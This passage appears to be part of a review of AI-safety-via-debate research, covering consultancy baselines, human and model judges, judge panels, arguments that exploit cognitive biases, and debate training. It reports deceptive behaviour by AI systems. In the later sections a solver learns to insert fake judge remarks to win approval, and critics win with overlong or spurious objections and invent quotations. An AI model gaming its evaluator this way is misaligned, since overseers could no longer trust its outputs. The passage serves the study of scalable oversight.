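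| Adviser argued for the wrong answer | 19% | 49% | 37% |

Judges did much better with an adviser who was right than they did after debates, where they achieved 70 per cent. If judges always reacted to advisers this way, consultancy would match debate once the adviser was right about 70 per cent of the time. Many current models are right more often than that on questions with known answers. Making the adviser argue for a falsehood half the time can therefore make debate look better than it would against an ordinary AI assistant.

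In 2024, Fabien Roger proposed a different baseline, open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this baseline because the adviser lacks a critic but doesn't have to defend an answer it would reject. When Kenton and colleagues let models choose their side, debate still had an advantage because wrong answers convinced judges less often than in consultancy.

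The argument for using the random adviser is that debate is meant for systems that may not be honest. Open consultancy will do well if the model happens to be honest, but because of the model's honesty rather than the procedure, which might fail with a model that had learned to mislead people.

A stronger defence of the random assignment is that, although it is artificial, it measures the incentive to be right that consultancy would create in training. Suppose judges accept a right adviser's answer with probability a and a wrong adviser's answer with probability b. If the adviser is wrong half the time, the judges' accuracy is (a + 1 − b)/2, which equals ½ + (a − b)/2. The difference a − b is how much an adviser who only wants to be believed gains by being right.

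In the COVID-19 experiment, judges accepted 84 per cent of single advisers' right answers and 63 per cent of their wrong ones, an advantage of 21 percentage points for being right. Debaters won 70 per cent of the time with the right answer and 30 per cent with the wrong one, an advantage of 40 points. These judges would have done better with an honest single adviser than with a debate, but debate gave a speaker who cared only about winning almost twice as much reason to be honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) likewise proposes comparing procedures by how much they favour telling the truth over deceiving.

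Lone advisers may have even less reason to be truthful outside this experiment. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five questions on subjects such as physics and probability with a model that argued for an assigned answer. Without feedback on whether they had been right, people were persuaded 48 per cent of the time by a model that had always been wrong and 38 per cent of the time by one that had always been right. The model that was right was more persuasive only when people were already very confident in their own answer. With feedback after each conversation, the wrong model persuaded people 21 per cent of the time and the right one 67 per cent.

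Some of debate's lead may come just from the judge hearing both sides. Researchers can test this with double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without replying to each other. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in an experiment by Samuel Arnesen and colleagues. The more of debate's benefit it captures, the less of that benefit depends on the debaters' ability to refute each other, which the theory of debate relies on.

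### When nothing is hidden

Researchers have since tried debates in which the judge lacks expertise or ability rather than access to a particular text. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used 100 questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, including mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three short turns. Each human judge read one debate, and the researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

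In the main condition, people's accuracy rose from 41 to 58 per cent after debate, while accuracy among people who questioned a single adviser (consultancy) fell from 51 to 49 per cent. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less conclusive. The debate group started 10 points lower and so had more room to improve. Its 9-point lead at the end could easily be chance, with groups of about 90 and 80 people.

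The evidence for a real but modest benefit is stronger if it includes participants from two further conditions, who read a debate and gave their own verdicts before discussing it with others. Across all three conditions, with roughly 320 people, accuracy rose from about 48 to 59 per cent. That is far below the 88 per cent in Khan's experiment, though the questions and debaters also differed.

In another condition, Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate also affects people's answers to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. The readers were right 58 per cent of the time, the same as people who answered the debated question, but in a group this small that is not clearly better than guessing.

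Models started with far more knowledge than people, and debate did less for them:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. A judge who is already right 85 per cent of the time can gain little from a procedure that gives the wrong answer equal time, and may become less accurate if the wrong answer is argued persuasively. When Claude Sonnet 4 was instructed to hold a false belief about the topic, debate lowered its accuracy from 13 to 8 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4 to 20 per cent. An instructed belief is an odd substitute for a real one, though,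 because a model may keep to it only because it was told to.

Elasky and colleagues had one model propose a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and another say whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge, which had all the information but couldn't easily solve the problem itself, then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers averaged each judge's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge couldn't score well by approving everything.

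Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points over open consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. It helped most on the visual puzzles, the tasks judges were worst at. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of these puzzles alone, while the model it was judging, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5 per cent. So a harder problem doesn't necessarily remove debate's advantage.

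The benefit of a critic depended on whether it could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could, and on whether the judge still checked for itself. In two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain from it. The judges in those pairs also tended to stop checking once they had a critic. For one of them, gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that rested on its own checking fell from 67–82 per cent without a critic to 16–31 per cent with one. With only five pairs, the researchers can't say which condition mattered more.

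In the three successful pairs, the judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's. In the terms used for teams, the judge made full use of its best adviser but didn't surpass it. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals hardly ever changed the verdict. The critic was free to agree with the solution, so this experiment tests the value of an honest second opinion more than the judge's resistance to a skilled liar.

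### More than one judge

A panel might judge a debate better than one person, since groups can correct individual errors. Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of people who had read the same debate. Majority votes were right 62.5 per cent of the time, and votes weighted by confidence were right 65 per cent of the time. These rates are about what Condorcet's theorem predicts for three independent judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time.

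Discussing a debate in small groups did not make people more accurate. They were right 63 per cent of the time before the discussion and 62 per cent after it. Like the partners who looked for a faint patch, they could not prove their answers to each other, and they also lacked the long series of trials in which those partners could learn to compare their confidence.

Discussion could make models less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of seven copies that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer 17 per cent of the time when they had been right and 9 per cent when they had been wrong. In panels of seven made up of different models, those figures were 11 and 28 per cent, and discussion raised the members' accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. The researchers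 also gave the judges in these mixed panels different personal backgrounds, so the gain may not come from the mix of models alone.

### Does skill favour the truth?

Debate will be useful for overseeing very capable systems only if the truthful side keeps its advantage as both debaters improve. Khan's results suggested that it does, and that in consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive advisers make judges less accurate. But in his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael pointed out that the model judge in that consultancy test had accepted the adviser's answer about 90 per cent of the time. A judge that does this will be right barely more than half the time, however skilled the adviser is.

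In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a judge whose confidence matched its accuracy and models to win debates about stories the judge couldn't see. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning, and Michael says this trend was significant only for debate. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that judge accuracy varied less with debater skill on questions about popular misconceptions. Stronger debaters didn't fool the judge more often, and accuracy depended on how capable the judge was.

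These experiments mostly made both sides more skilful at once. But a debater can also become more persuasive in ways that have nothing to do with the truth. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used four detective stories in which one debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, filling them with jargon, basing them on logical fallacies, or repeatedly returning to an early piece of information.

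In a study with 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). It could help either side, so this kind of skill makes the verdict depend less on the truth. Only 30 per cent of judges could tell which side was using such a technique. They chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges.

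Two features of the design probably exaggerate the danger. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and moved none the other way. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or complain about the jargon.

The truthful side did badly in any case, winning only about half the time overall. It won 63 per cent of the time when it spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. With so few stories, the two in which it spoke first may simply have been easier. Judges had not read the stories and had no tool for checking what the debaters said about them, although the debaters were told not to invent facts. That may be partly why the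 truthful side did so much worse here than in Khan's experiment, but the choice of a misleading suspect could also explain it. Judges who wrote that they had focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others who explained their verdicts.

Training provides a harder test, because a model can discover a judge's weaknesses by trial and error. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, one model learned to play both a solver that answers a mathematics question and a critic that argues the answer is wrong. A smaller model judged them. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

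When the solver trained without a critic, its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell, while the judge approved of its answers more and more. The solver had learned to insert remarks that seemed to come from the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed close to that. Rewarding the solver directly for right answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the difference between that and the peak without a critic. The more important gain is that accuracy did not collapse, because someone training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

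This happened only because the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solver was right. A cap of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. A separate team, Wells and colleagues (2026), found that debate training made solvers more accurate, but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

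The critic also learned to misquote the solver's answer. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length, the critic regularly invented quotations, and the judge often believed them even though it had the answer. Access to the original text therefore protects against false quotations only if the judge checks them, although a reply from the solver partly made up for a judge that didn't.

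It was also hard for the critic to win by telling the truth. In a further test, the researchers rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant attacking or defending the solver's answer. It improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to recognise wrong answers when its task was to classify them, so the difficulty lay more in persuading the judge than in finding the truth.
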